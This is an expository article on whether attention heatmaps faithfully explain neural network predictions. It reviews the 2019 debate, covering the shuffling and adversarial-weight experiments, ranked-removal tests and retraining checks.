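# Attention weights as explanations in transformers: causal influence and the choice of layer

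## What an attention weight is and what a heatmap claims

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as a sentence, by updating every position with information from the other positions. Nearly all large language models are transformers, and so are many models that classify images, proteins and medical scans. For each update, the network computes attention weights, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much one position takes from each position in the sequence. The weights are easy to extract and draw as a heatmap, a grid of shaded cells. Researchers have used these heatmaps for more than a decade to explain why a model produced a given output, but since 2019 they have also argued over whether the heatmaps do explain it.

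### From translation to text classifiers

Attention came out of machine translation. The neural translation systems of the time had two halves, an encoder that read the source sentence and a decoder that wrote the translation. Both were recurrent networks, which go through a sequence in order and carry a running summary from one word to the next. The encoder had to pack the whole sentence into one vector (a list of numbers) of fixed length, and translations got worse as sentences got longer. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept one vector for every source word instead. For each word of the translation, the decoder took a fresh weighted sum of these vectors:

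cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

Here hⱼ is the vector for source word j, and αᵢⱼ is its weight when the decoder writes word i. A small network scores each hⱼ against the decoder's current state. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, so the weights are all positive and sum to 1. For models trained on English and French sentences of up to 50 words, adding attention raised BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, from 17.82 to 26.75.

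The heatmap appeared in the same paper. Bahdanau and colleagues put the English words along one side of a grid and the French words along the other, and shaded each cell by its weight. Most of the bright cells lay on the diagonal. They moved off it where the two languages order their words differently, as when French "zone" lined up with "Area", two words further along in "European Economic Area". Bahdanau and colleagues read the grid as showing which source positions mattered more for each translated word. Anyone who knows both languages can check that reading by eye, which made it persuasive. But the paper notes that each hⱼ contains information about the whole sentence, with a focus on the words around position j, so even in this first attention heatmap a bright cell stood for a summary centred on a word rather than the word itself.

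Within months the practice had spread to images. *Show, Attend and Tell* (2015), on captioning photographs, lists the ability to visualise what the model "sees" among the advantages of attention. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) cites several papers from 2015 to 2018 that used the weights to explain neural networks. Jain and Wiegreffe, who had taken opposite sides in the 2019 debate, recall practical motives in their joint talk, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (2023). Jain wanted to help curators find the relevant parts of medical documents, and Wiegreffe worked on assigning diagnosis codes to hospital notes. Attention seemed well suited to these tasks. As *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) observes, the state of a recurrent network is opaque, whereas attention weights form an explicit map from token to token that resembles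 human reading.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) describes the simple design of the text classifiers of those years. A recurrent network processes the text in both directions and produces one state per word. A single attention mechanism weights those states, and an output layer turns the weighted sum into a class. Each text therefore has only one set of attention weights, one per word, directly below the output layer, so there is no need to choose which weights to plot.

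### Inside a transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a model that drops the recurrent network and uses attention alone to move information between positions. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the sequence. Each layer in a stack then updates these vectors. The vector at a position after a given layer is that position's hidden state.

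Each layer contains several attention heads, which run side by side. A head multiplies the hidden state at every position by three learned matrices of its own and so gets three shorter vectors per position: a query, a key and a value. To update one position, the head compares that position's query with the keys of all positions. The better a key matches, the more of the corresponding value vector goes into the update. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation fits in two lines:

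A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

head output = AV

The product QKᵀ holds one score for every pair of positions. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a query or key vector, keeps the scores from growing with that length. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores push softmax into a range where training signals almost vanish. Softmax works on each row separately, so row *i* of A holds the weights that position *i* gives to every position, and the row sums to 1. A heatmap displays the matrix A, which is the head's attention map.

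Suppose a position's scaled scores for three tokens are 2, 1 and 0. Softmax turns them into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then returns 0.67 times the first value vector, plus 0.24 times the second, plus 0.09 times the third. It takes in one hidden state per position and outputs one weighted sum per position. Later layers receive these sums but not the weights used to compute them.

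The layer joins the outputs of its heads, multiplies them by an output matrix and adds the result to its input hidden states. This addition, called the residual connection, carries each position's old vector forward whatever the heads contribute, so information can bypass the heads. A feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately, with a second residual connection around it.

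How a transformer uses its final hidden states depends on the task. A model that generates text predicts the next token from the final hidden state at the last position. Classifiers often follow *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), which places a special token, written [CLS], in front of every input. The classification layer takes only the final hidden state at [CLS] as input. This token corresponds to no word, as *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) points out, and its place in the sequence has no meaning. Any information it holds about the text has come from other positions, through the attention heads, over many layers. The arrangement is still common, though *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites evidence that other tokens and intermediate layers hold useful information that the [CLS] vector discards.

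Transformers have many heads in many layers, so a single input now produces many heatmaps. Jain and Wiegreffe describe the older classifiers as "single layer, single query, single head" and contrast them with a LLaMA language model with 13 billion parameters.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Attention maps for one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent classifier with attention (Bastings and Filippova) | 1 | 1 | 1, with a single row |
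| Encoder of the first transformer (Vaswani and colleagues) | 6 | 8 | 48 |
| BERT, base size (Devlin and colleagues) | 12 | 12 | 144 |
| BERT, large size (Devlin and colleagues) | 24 | 16 | 384 |
| LLaMA 13B (Jain and Wiegreffe) | 40 | 40 | 1,600 |

Each LLaMA map has one row per token, so an input of 100 tokens produces about 160,000 rows of weights, whereas the older classifier produced one.

### Three claims in one picture

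Vaswani and colleagues hoped that attention "could yield more interpretable models", and they closed their paper with heatmaps. In one, many heads link the verb "making" to the distant words that complete the phrase "making … more difficult". In another, two heads seem to resolve what "its" refers to. The heatmaps all come from layer 5 of 6 and show selected heads.

Someone who offers such a picture as the explanation of an output commits to three separate claims.

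An attention weight is the share of one value vector in one sum inside one head. The most obvious reading of a heatmap is that a position with a large weight had a large effect on the output. That reading goes beyond what the weight measures, because the map does not show what the vector contained or what the rest of the network did with the sum.

A heatmap's labels imply a second claim, that the weight in a column labelled "difficult" is attention to that word. But above the first layer, the head multiplies a vector that already contains information from other positions. Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, ran into this problem when they tried to study abstraction by reading the weights between words such as "Labradoodle" and "dog". They traced hidden states up through the network and found that by the middle layers a state's similarity to its original token vector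 had dropped substantially. The paper does not give the size of the drop, and low similarity does not prove that the token's identity is gone, since a later layer could store it in a different form. They also shuffled the token vectors, added noise to the attention scores and swapped positions, and the resulting maps still looked linguistically structured. This finding is more worrying than the first for anyone who trusts a map because it looks sensible.

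Finally, showing one heatmap implies that it is the right one among the 144 or 1,600 available. Jain and Wiegreffe describe a common shortcut for BERT, which is to take the final layer's row of weights for [CLS] and aggregate it over the heads. This is a reasonable guess because the classifier's prediction is based on the final layer's [CLS] vector, but it leaves out all the mixing in the layers below. Other researchers merge the maps of all layers into one, for example with attention rollout.

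Any of these claims can fail while the other two hold. For example, a weight may accurately measure a position's influence even if that position no longer represents its word, or if the head has little effect on the output. Each claim therefore needs its own test, and the sections below cover them in turn.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Explanations are judged by two different standards. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. An explanation can be one without the other, which the paper shows can be dangerous with the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will rely on reasoning that the model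 never used.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue against judging an explanation's faithfulness by asking people whether it looks right or whether it helps them. To show that an unfaithful explanation can still help, they imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users will soon learn to trust the answers whose heatmaps highlight content words, and they will make better decisions, even though none of the heatmaps accurately shows what the model relied on. People cannot judge faithfulness by inspection either, because if they understood the model that well they would not need the explanation.

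Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful an explanation method is, and for which models and inputs, rather than requiring it to be perfect. Any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it misleads. They also point out, without endorsing it, that heatmaps rest on the assumption that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. A word like "not" gives a reason to doubt this assumption, because it works by changing the effect of its neighbours.

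Attention heatmaps often do well on plausibility, and much of the literature does not test anything else. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviewed studies from 2020 to early 2024 that explain attention-based models, mostly models that combine text with images or other data. Attention-based techniques were the most common kind of explanation. The review also grouped studies by how they evaluated their explanations, with 47 entries under qualitative human judgement and 18 under faithfulness. Some studies were in both groups.

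Papers still present attention weights as explanations, even after the debate over that practice. *Structure-aware deep learning enhances m6A prediction* describes a transformer that predicts where RNA carries a chemical mark called m6A. To interpret the model, the researchers averaged the final layer's attention maps into one number per nucleotide in the RNA sequence, and wrote that this profile "reflects the relative contribution of each nucleotide to the overall prediction". That sentence contains all three claims: that weight equals contribution, that a final-layer position still represents its nucleotide, and that the final layer is the one to read. The researchers then searched the high-attention stretches for recurring patterns and treated those missing from the databases as possible new regulatory elements. When a pattern matches a known one, the high weights do mark a real biological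 feature, although the prediction need not have depended on it. The unmatched patterns lack even this evidence of biological relevance.

Other recent work is more guarded. Karimi and Rezaeian (2026), in *Explainability in transformer-based models*, still write that attention gives insight into which parts of the data contribute more to predictions, but they warn that the weights alone may not be faithful. *Transformer‐Based PET/CT Fusion Enables Preoperative Prediction and Prognostic Stratification*, a study of lung cancer scans, reports average weights of 0.20 and 0.18 for two of its eight inputs and roughly 0.08 to 0.12 for the rest, and tells readers to treat these figures as descriptive, not as measures of importance. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) reviews the 2019 arguments and concludes that attention scores over the sentences of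 a legal case "definitely provide some useful explanation". In support, the paper deletes the sentences with the highest scores and checks how the predictions change. This is a better test than inspecting a heatmap, but it only shows whether the sentences mattered and leaves open whether the prediction depended on the weights.

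## Changing the weights and watching the prediction

To find out whether a prediction depended on the attention weights, researchers have to change those weights, leave the rest of the model alone and compare the predictions before and after. Two groups did this independently in 2019, and their papers opened the debate over attention as explanation. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) concluded that attention weights do not explain predictions. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance and "by no means a fail-safe indicator".

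Neither group tested a transformer. Their models encoded a text with a recurrent network, a convolutional network (which mixes each word only with its near neighbours), or no mixing between words at all. They then took an attention-weighted sum just below the output layer. Much of the later debate also concerned such models. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still cites this as a reason to revisit the question in language models that generate text.

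### Three measures

Kendall's tau compares two rankings of the same items. It is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on 70% of pairs, compared with 50% for two unrelated rankings.

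The total variation distance between two predictions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities. With two classes, it equals the size of the change in either class's probability.

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two probability distributions p and q, such as two sets of attention weights, by averaging how far each lies from their midpoint m = (p + q)/2:

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m)

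The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two attention distributions is 0 when they are identical. It reaches its maximum of log 2, or about 0.69, when no position has weight in both distributions, because each nonzero weight is then twice the midpoint at that position.

### Agreement with gradients and deletion

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, words with large weights should also rank high on other measures of importance, and different weights should produce a different prediction. They tested both expectations on seven binary classification tasks, four question-answering tasks and one natural language inference task, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their main model was a BiLSTM, a common recurrent network that reads text in both directions. For comparison, they also used an averaging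 encoder, which computes each word's vector from that word alone. Most of their reported results use Bahdanau and colleagues' attention scoring method, but the scaled dot product, which transformers use, gave comparable results.

For the first expectation, Jain and Wallace compared the attention ranking of the words in each text with two others. The gradient ranking orders words by how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word's input. They blocked the gradient at the attention mechanism to leave out any effect a word has by changing the weights, because they wanted to know how much each word matters given the weights in the heatmap. The leave-one-out ranking orders words by the total variation distance between the original prediction and the prediction they got when they deleted that word and reran the whole model, including attention.

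The table gives the average Kendall's tau between attention and these rankings for some of the datasets. Where a cell has two figures, there is one for each class.

| Dataset | BiLSTM, gradients | BiLSTM, leave-one-out | Averaging encoder, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentiment of single sentences) | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.69 / 0.69 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.05 / 0.14 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
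| AG News (world or business) | 0.42 / 0.35 | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.77 / 0.75 |
| Diabetes (hospital discharge notes) | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.44 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 |
| CNN (questions about news articles) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

With the BiLSTM, the agreement is modest, and on 20 Newsgroups there is almost none. On the hospital notes, the correlation is statistically significant for every text, mainly because the notes are about 2,000 words long and even a weak correlation is significant in a sample that large.

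The averaging encoder agrees much better. Jain and Wallace suspect that the BiLSTM does worse because, unlike the averaging encoder, it mixes information between words before the model computes the weights. If they are right, the problem is mostly that the heatmap labels each weight with a single word when the weight applies to a mixture of words. The averaging models were about as accurate as the BiLSTM on classification but markedly worse on question answering.

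Jain and Wallace acknowledge that Kendall's tau has a weakness here. It counts every pair of words equally, but most words in a long text are irrelevant, so their order may be little more than noise. That noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, yet those two agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by roughly 0.2 to 0.25 on average. Natural language inference was an exception. The data do not rule out good agreement between attention and the other measures on the top few words, which matters because few people who look at a heatmap read past the brightest cells.

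*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) relays a more basic objection from Neely and colleagues, who argue that agreement between measures is a poor test because it assumes that one of them is close to right. Neely and colleagues found little correlation among a range of such measures. Jain and Wallace had not claimed that gradients or deletion measured importance correctly, and they called how strong the correlation should be "admittedly subjective". A low tau therefore shows that at least one of the two rankings is a poor guide to importance, but not which one.

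### Shuffling the weights

The second expectation does not depend on any rival measure. Jain and Wallace ran the encoder once on each text and kept its vectors. They then shuffled the attention weights among the words, recomputed the output from the same vectors and measured the total variation distance between the new prediction and the original. They repeated the shuffle 100 times per text and took the median distance.

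For many texts, moving the attention weights to arbitrary words hardly changed the prediction. The median change for these texts was close to zero, even where one word had held most of the weight and a heatmap would have shown one or two bright words.

Jain and Wallace call predicting diabetes from hospital notes the exception. When the model had predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in such notes are nearly conclusive, so the prediction drops if the weight moves away from those words.

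### Searching for adversarial weights

Besides shuffling the attention weights at random, Jain and Wallace searched for weights that differ as much as possible from the original ones but leave the prediction practically unchanged. They called these weights adversarial attention. They ran the search separately for each text and kept the trained model fixed.

1. Run the model and keep the encoder's vectors, the original weights α̂ and the prediction ŷ.
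2. Choose a tolerance ε for the change in the prediction. Jain and Wallace used 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering, where there are more possible answers.
3. Look for k new sets of weights α⁽¹⁾, …, α⁽ᵏ⁾ that maximise

   Σᵢ JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α̂) + 1/(k(k−1)) Σᵢ﹤ⱼ JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α⁽ʲ⁾)

   while the prediction under each set stays within ε of ŷ in total variation distance. The first sum rewards distance from the original weights, and the second rewards variety among the new ones.
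4. Among the sets that respect the tolerance, record the largest divergence from the original weights.

In practice an optimiser adjusts the weights by small steps, and a penalty for exceeding the tolerance replaces the strict limit. (The paper prints the penalty with a plus sign, but a search for a maximum has to subtract it.)

The recorded divergences often came close to the ceiling of 0.69, so the new weights barely overlapped with the old. Large divergences were only slightly harder to reach when a single word held most of the original weight, and every dataset had texts with one dominant word and a very different set of weights that gave the same prediction. The diabetes notes were again an exception, because the search could not move the weights far for patients the model judged diabetic, though it could for the others.

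The paper's main example is a hostile film review that includes the phrase "what a waste of time". The model gives it a score of 0.01, clearly negative, and the heatmap highlights "waste". The adversarial weights highlight "was" instead, and the score is still 0.01. Randomly shuffling this review's attention weights changes the output by a median of 0.006, and the correlation between its attention weights and gradients is 0.29. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the verdict, so a heatmap that singles out either is misleading.

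That argument is a little hasty, because in a two-way recurrent network the state at "was" may well carry information about "waste". The two heatmaps would then point to two copies of the same evidence, and the example would count more against the heatmap's labels than against the weights. Another example, which Chaszczewicz reprints, is even weaker. The text reads "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question is where Sandra is. The adversarial weights move from "garden" in Sandra's sentence to "garden" in John's, and the prediction changes by only 0.003. But because both sentences end in the same word, a model that draws on either will answer "garden".

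### Why the prediction stays put

The output layer makes some of this unavoidable. In the two-class models, the prediction depends on a single number, θ · Σ αₜhₜ, where hₜ is the vector for word t and θ holds the output layer's parameters. This can be rewritten as

Σ αₜsₜ, with sₜ = θ · hₜ

so each word's vector has a fixed score sₜ, and the prediction depends only on the weighted average of the scores. Any weights with the same average give exactly the same prediction. An average film review in the larger of the two sentiment datasets has 179 words and so 179 weights. They must satisfy two conditions, summing to 1 and matching the original average, which leaves 177 directions in which they can vary. Other weights that give the same prediction therefore almost always exist, and the search measures how far away they can lie.

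Confident predictions allow the weights to change even more. If the original output is 0.01 and the tolerance is 0.01, any output between 0 and 0.02 passes, so the average score can fall without limit. The diabetes exception is also consistent with this reasoning, because if only a few words in a note have high scores, no set of weights can reach a high average without them.

The effect of changing the weights also depends on how similar the vectors are. If all the hₜ were identical, every set of weights would return the same vector. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) found that the hidden states of recurrent classifiers are fairly similar. They measured conicity, the average cosine similarity between each hidden state and the mean of all hidden states in the text. A conicity of 1 means that all the states point in the same direction.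 Across their datasets, the states of a standard LSTM had conicities between 0.43 and 0.77. The conicity was 0.69 on the film reviews, compared with 0.08 for vectors with random directions.

They then trained models with a penalty on conicity. On the same film reviews, conicity fell from 0.69 to 0.08, while accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 88.5%. In these models, shuffling the weights did change the predictions, and attention matched gradient-based measures more closely. The insensitivity to shuffling that Jain and Wallace observed is therefore partly due to how standard recurrent networks encode text, and a different training objective can remove much of it.

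The effect of changing attention weights depends on the task. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) shuffled the attention weights of trained models and measured accuracy. On four single-text classification tasks, accuracy fell by 0.9 to 7.8 percentage points. On natural language inference, it fell from 75.7% to about 35%, roughly what guessing among three labels would give. On the simplest of three artificial question-answering tasks, it fell from 96% to 28%.

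The design of these models explains much of the contrast. In the basic version for paired texts, the output layer receives only a weighted sum of vectors from one text. The other text, such as the question, affects the answer only by setting the weights, so shuffling the weights removes the question's influence. The adversarial results are consistent with this. Jain and Wallace also found very different weights that gave the same output on these tasks, because a deliberate search can find weights that preserve the answer even though a random shuffle usually changes it.

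Jain and Wallace acknowledge that they tested only a few kinds of attention, mostly on recurrent networks, and no tasks such as translation in which the output is a sequence. They also note that a prediction may have more than one adequate explanation, so an alternative heatmap does not necessarily discredit the original. Finally, they concede that the trained attention mechanism might be unlikely to produce the adversarial weights, which anticipates the objection that the experiment separated the weights from the model that produces them.

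### Removing one weight at a time

Serrano and Smith set attention an easier test. Jain and Wallace's comparisons with gradients and deletion measure the importance of the original words, so a low score can come from the weights or from the encoder's mixing of the words. Serrano and Smith tested only whether the weights correctly rank the importance of the vectors that the encoder passes to the attention mechanism, which they describe as the lowest standard that attention might be expected to meet. If the weights fail this test, the encoder's mixing cannot fully explain the low scores.

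Serrano and Smith trained 24 classifiers, one for each combination of four datasets, two structures (hierarchical and flat) and three encoders. The datasets were Yahoo Answers questions, sorted into ten topics, and reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp, sorted into five or ten ratings. The hierarchical models use attention twice, first to combine the words of each sentence and then to combine the sentences. The flat models use it once, over all the words. Serrano and Smith changed only the final set of weights, which belong to sentences in the hierarchical models and to words in the flat ones.

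The basic operation is to set one attention weight to zero, rescale the others so that they sum to 1 again, and rerun the output layer. For instance, if the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, removing the first leaves 0.73 and 0.27. Without the rescaling, the weighted sum would shrink towards zero, giving the output layer a kind of input that did not occur in training.

A line of algebra shows what this operation measures. If the removed vector is h, its weight is α and the rescaled average of the remaining vectors is m, then the weighted sum changes by

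α(m − h)

The effect of changing an attention weight depends on the size of the weight and on how much its vector differs from the others. Even a large weight has little effect if its vector resembles the others. Mohankumar and colleagues found this situation in recurrent networks.

Serrano and Smith first compared the item with the largest weight to a random item from the same text. Removing the top item nearly always changed the output distribution more, and in most of the exceptions the two weights were almost equal. But even when the top weight exceeded the random one by 0.4, the difference between the effects of removing the two items was often close to zero.

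They also counted how often a removal changed the predicted class, which they call a decision flip. The table shows the results for the hierarchical models with a recurrent encoder, as percentages of test texts.

| Dataset | Only the top item flips the decision | Only the random item flips it | Both do | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
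| Amazon | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

When only one of the two removals flips the decision, it is about three to nine times as likely to be the removal of the largest weight as that of a random one. For most texts, though, neither removal changes the decision. Serrano and Smith found this startling because these models usually weigh ten or fewer sentences. They suggest that redundancy is part of the reason. A question about sport, for example, may reveal its topic in several sentences, any of which is enough. If removing one weight leaves the decision unchanged, the model may not have used that sentence, or the same evidence may appear in another.

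### Removing weights in ranked order

To account for redundancy, Serrano and Smith removed items one at a time from the top of a ranking until the decision flipped. With a good ranking, this should take few removals. Ideally they would have compared each result with the smallest set of items whose removal flips the decision, but the number of possible sets doubles with every added item. Instead, they compared four orderings: random, by attention weight, by gradient, and by the product of weight and gradient. The gradient is the rate at which the probability of the predicted class changes with each attention weight. If removing items in gradient order flips a decision after fewer removals than attention order does, the attention ranking cannot have put the smallest sufficient set at the top.

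The attention order often needed fewer removals than the random order, but usually more than the gradient order. Sixteen of the 24 models had a recurrent or convolutional encoder. In ten of these, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the texts on which the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those on which the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1.

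For most models, the gradient and product orders flipped decisions after removing less of the original attention than the attention order did, often about 0.25 less out of a total of 1. Serrano and Smith take this as evidence that the rankings differ near the top, not only among the many tiny weights at the bottom. This bears on a possibility Jain and Wallace left open, that attention is right about the top few words, although the two studies rank different things.

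When only one item was removed, choosing the item with the largest attention weight flipped more decisions than choosing the one with the largest gradient in 14 of the 24 models. In the flat recurrent model on IMDB, attention flipped 14.6% of decisions and gradients flipped 11.0%. Choosing the item with the largest product of weight and gradient flipped 18.5%, and the product beat attention in all 24 models. This is expected, because the product is a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the weight to zero. The gradient-based rankings therefore have an advantage in this test, since they contain information about the quantity that the experiment changes. Serrano and Smith present these rankings only as proof that better rankings than attention exist, not as correct ones.

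Every ordering often required removing many words to change the decision. In some of the flat models, which weigh hundreds of words, the decision on a typical text changed only after nearly all of them were removed. These figures exclude texts whose decision never changed, so they understate how many removals were needed. Even a perfect ranking would be of limited use to a reader who had to consider hundreds of words at once.

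The encoder made a large difference, as it had for Jain and Wallace. Flat models with a convolutional encoder changed their decisions much sooner than recurrent ones, and models with no encoder changed theirs sooner still. Serrano and Smith conclude that recurrent networks spread the evidence from a few informative words across the states of many others. Without an encoder, attention ranked items about as well as gradients did, or better. The random order also flipped decisions faster in most of these models, which suggests that part of the speed-up came from their decisions being more fragile.

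Serrano and Smith note that a decision flip is a coarse signal. It doesn't capture changes too small to alter the predicted class, and it would be little use for translation or text generation, where almost any change alters the output. They also note that models with several heads, or with attention in many layers, might behave differently.

### Three separate findings

Later papers often merge these results into the single claim that attention does not explain predictions. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, for example, credits Serrano and Smith with showing a weak correlation between attention and importance. Jain and Wallace reported the correlation coefficients, while Serrano and Smith compared the effects of removing items, and the two findings support different conclusions.

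The shuffled and adversarial weights show that the same trained model would have made nearly the same prediction with other weights. This non-uniqueness does not imply that the actual weights misrepresent what happened. Suppose two sentences both reveal that a question is about sport, and the model puts most of its weight on one of them. Moving the weight to the other would leave the prediction unchanged, but the original heatmap would still correctly show which sentence's vector contributed most. Non-uniqueness does refute the stronger claim that the model reached its answer only because it attended to that sentence.

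The low values of Kendall's tau show that attention weights agree only weakly with gradients and leave-one-out deletion on how to rank individual words. The values would be just as low if attention were right and the other two measures were wrong, but this is less likely because those two agree better with each other.

Serrano and Smith removed vectors in ranked order and counted how many had to go before the model's decision changed. By this measure, attention is often a poor ranking of the vectors it multiplies. This is the most damaging of the three results for anyone who uses a heatmap to find what a prediction depended on, because the test is undemanding and a simple alternative still outperforms the attention weights. The result also does not rely on the adversarial search, so the objection that those weights were artificial does not refute it.

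## The reply: tests that retrain the model

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that no trained model had produced the shuffled and adversarial weights used in the 2019 experiments. They proposed four tests, most of which involve retraining a model. But they were convinced by Jain and Wallace's finding that attention correlates only weakly with other measures of importance.

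### Two arguments and an early answer

Their first argument is that attention weights depend on the rest of the model. The component that computes them learns together with the encoder and the output layer, and each adapts to the others. People treated attention as an explanation because the model had learned to put its weight on particular words, and overwriting the weights removes that reason. They argue that a rival explanation needs a rival model that produces the alternative weights by itself across a whole dataset. Jain and Wallace had instead fitted separate weights to each text. Bibal and colleagues, who surveyed the debate, report that Ju and colleagues went further and denied that a network with overwritten weights counts as a trained model.

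The second argument is that attention offers one possible explanation, not the only one. Many different sets of weights can give the same prediction, so finding a second set does not discredit the first. This is correct, but it only removes an objection to the original heatmap and gives no positive reason to believe the heatmap.

Jain pressed that point before the four tests appeared, in a blog post replying to the one in which Wiegreffe and Pinter first published their arguments. According to Jain and Wiegreffe's later summary, he agreed that the proper object of study is the attention model rather than a single heatmap, and that a prediction can have several valid causes. He then asked why papers show heatmaps for a handful of examples, and whether attention identifies the cause the model used. In their revised paper, Jain and Wallace add that a model with several plausible explanations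 should highlight all of them, though they accept that some readers will settle for one that is sufficient.

### Does the task need attention?

For the first test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a two-way LSTM that gave every word the same weight and compared it with the ordinary model on six of the two-class datasets. They measured F1, which combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right, with a maximum of 1. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes notes. It fell less on anemia (0.938 to 0.899) and film reviews (0.902 to 0.879), and by less than 0.01 on single-sentence sentiment (0.831 to 0.822), 20 Newsgroups (0.942 to 0.934) and AG News (0.964 to 0.960).

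They concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped the two news datasets from the remaining tests. This somewhat weakens the earlier results, because the lowest correlations Jain and Wallace reported came from 20 Newsgroups, where learned attention contributes almost nothing.

Still, the test shows more about the task than about the trained model. A network with equal weights from the start can learn to solve the task with its other parts, but a network trained with learned attention weights may rely on them. Vashishth and colleagues separated the two cases by imposing equal weights either throughout training or only afterwards. The table shows accuracy in per cent, except for translation, where the score is BLEU.

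| Task | Learned weights | Equal weights from the start | Equal weights imposed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 90.7 | 89.9 | 84.4 |
| Yelp ratings | 66.7 | 66.2 | 60.4 |
| Natural language inference (SNLI) | 75.7 | 33.9 | 32.8 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 63.4 | 32.6 | 7.5 |
| English–German translation (Multi30k) | 31.3 | 20.9 | 1.9 |

Attention is barely needed for film reviews, but a model trained with attention loses about six points when it is removed. A dataset on which equal weights do well is therefore a poor choice for studying attention, although models trained on it may still depend on their attention weights. Attention is clearly necessary for translation and for tasks with paired texts.

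Vashishth and colleagues explain the contrast by comparing attention to a gate. When the input is a single text, a word's score depends only on its own hidden state and fixed parameters, so attention only scales each state up or down. They infer that such weights do not reflect the reasoning behind a prediction. This inference seems too quick, since a gate that lets one state through and holds back the rest determines what the output layer receives. The comparison does explain why a network can work without the gate.

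They also asked people to judge whether the three words with the largest weights were relevant to the prediction. For each of two tasks, people judged 100 texts with the original weights and 100 with shuffled weights. With shuffled weights, the model was right but the words were irrelevant in 74.5% of cases on film reviews. On simple question answering, this happened in only 14.5% of cases, and in 63.5% the answer was wrong and the words were irrelevant.

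Transformers departed from the single-text pattern. As Vashishth and colleagues shuffled weights in more layers of BERT, performance fell substantially even on single texts. They point out that a transformer computes each weight from two positions, so the comparison with a gate no longer holds. The experiment shows that BERT needs its attention weights, but not that any particular map ranks the words correctly, because shuffling whole layers disrupts nearly all movement of information between positions.

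### Retraining from other starting points

A neural network begins training with random parameter values set by a number called the seed. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same model with eight different seeds and compared the attention weights to see how much they vary without an adversary. The weights were surprisingly stable when the model classified the sentiment of single sentences. They varied a great deal on diabetes notes that the model judged negative, which makes the large divergences that Jain and Wallace found there less impressive.

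If a model trained from a different seed makes the same prediction with a different heatmap, a reader who sees only one of the heatmaps learns something about one training run, but perhaps little about how the task is done. Each heatmap could still be faithful to its own model.

### Lending the weights to a simpler network

The third test transfers attention weights from an LSTM to a simpler model. Wiegreffe and Pinter built a network that processes each word without access to its neighbours, then takes a weighted sum of the results. They fixed the weights for each text in advance and trained the rest of the network. If the LSTM's weights mark useful words, the simple network should do better with them than with equal weights or weights it learns itself. The table gives the F1 scores.

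| Weights used by the word-level network | Diabetes | Anemia | Single-sentence sentiment | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from a trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

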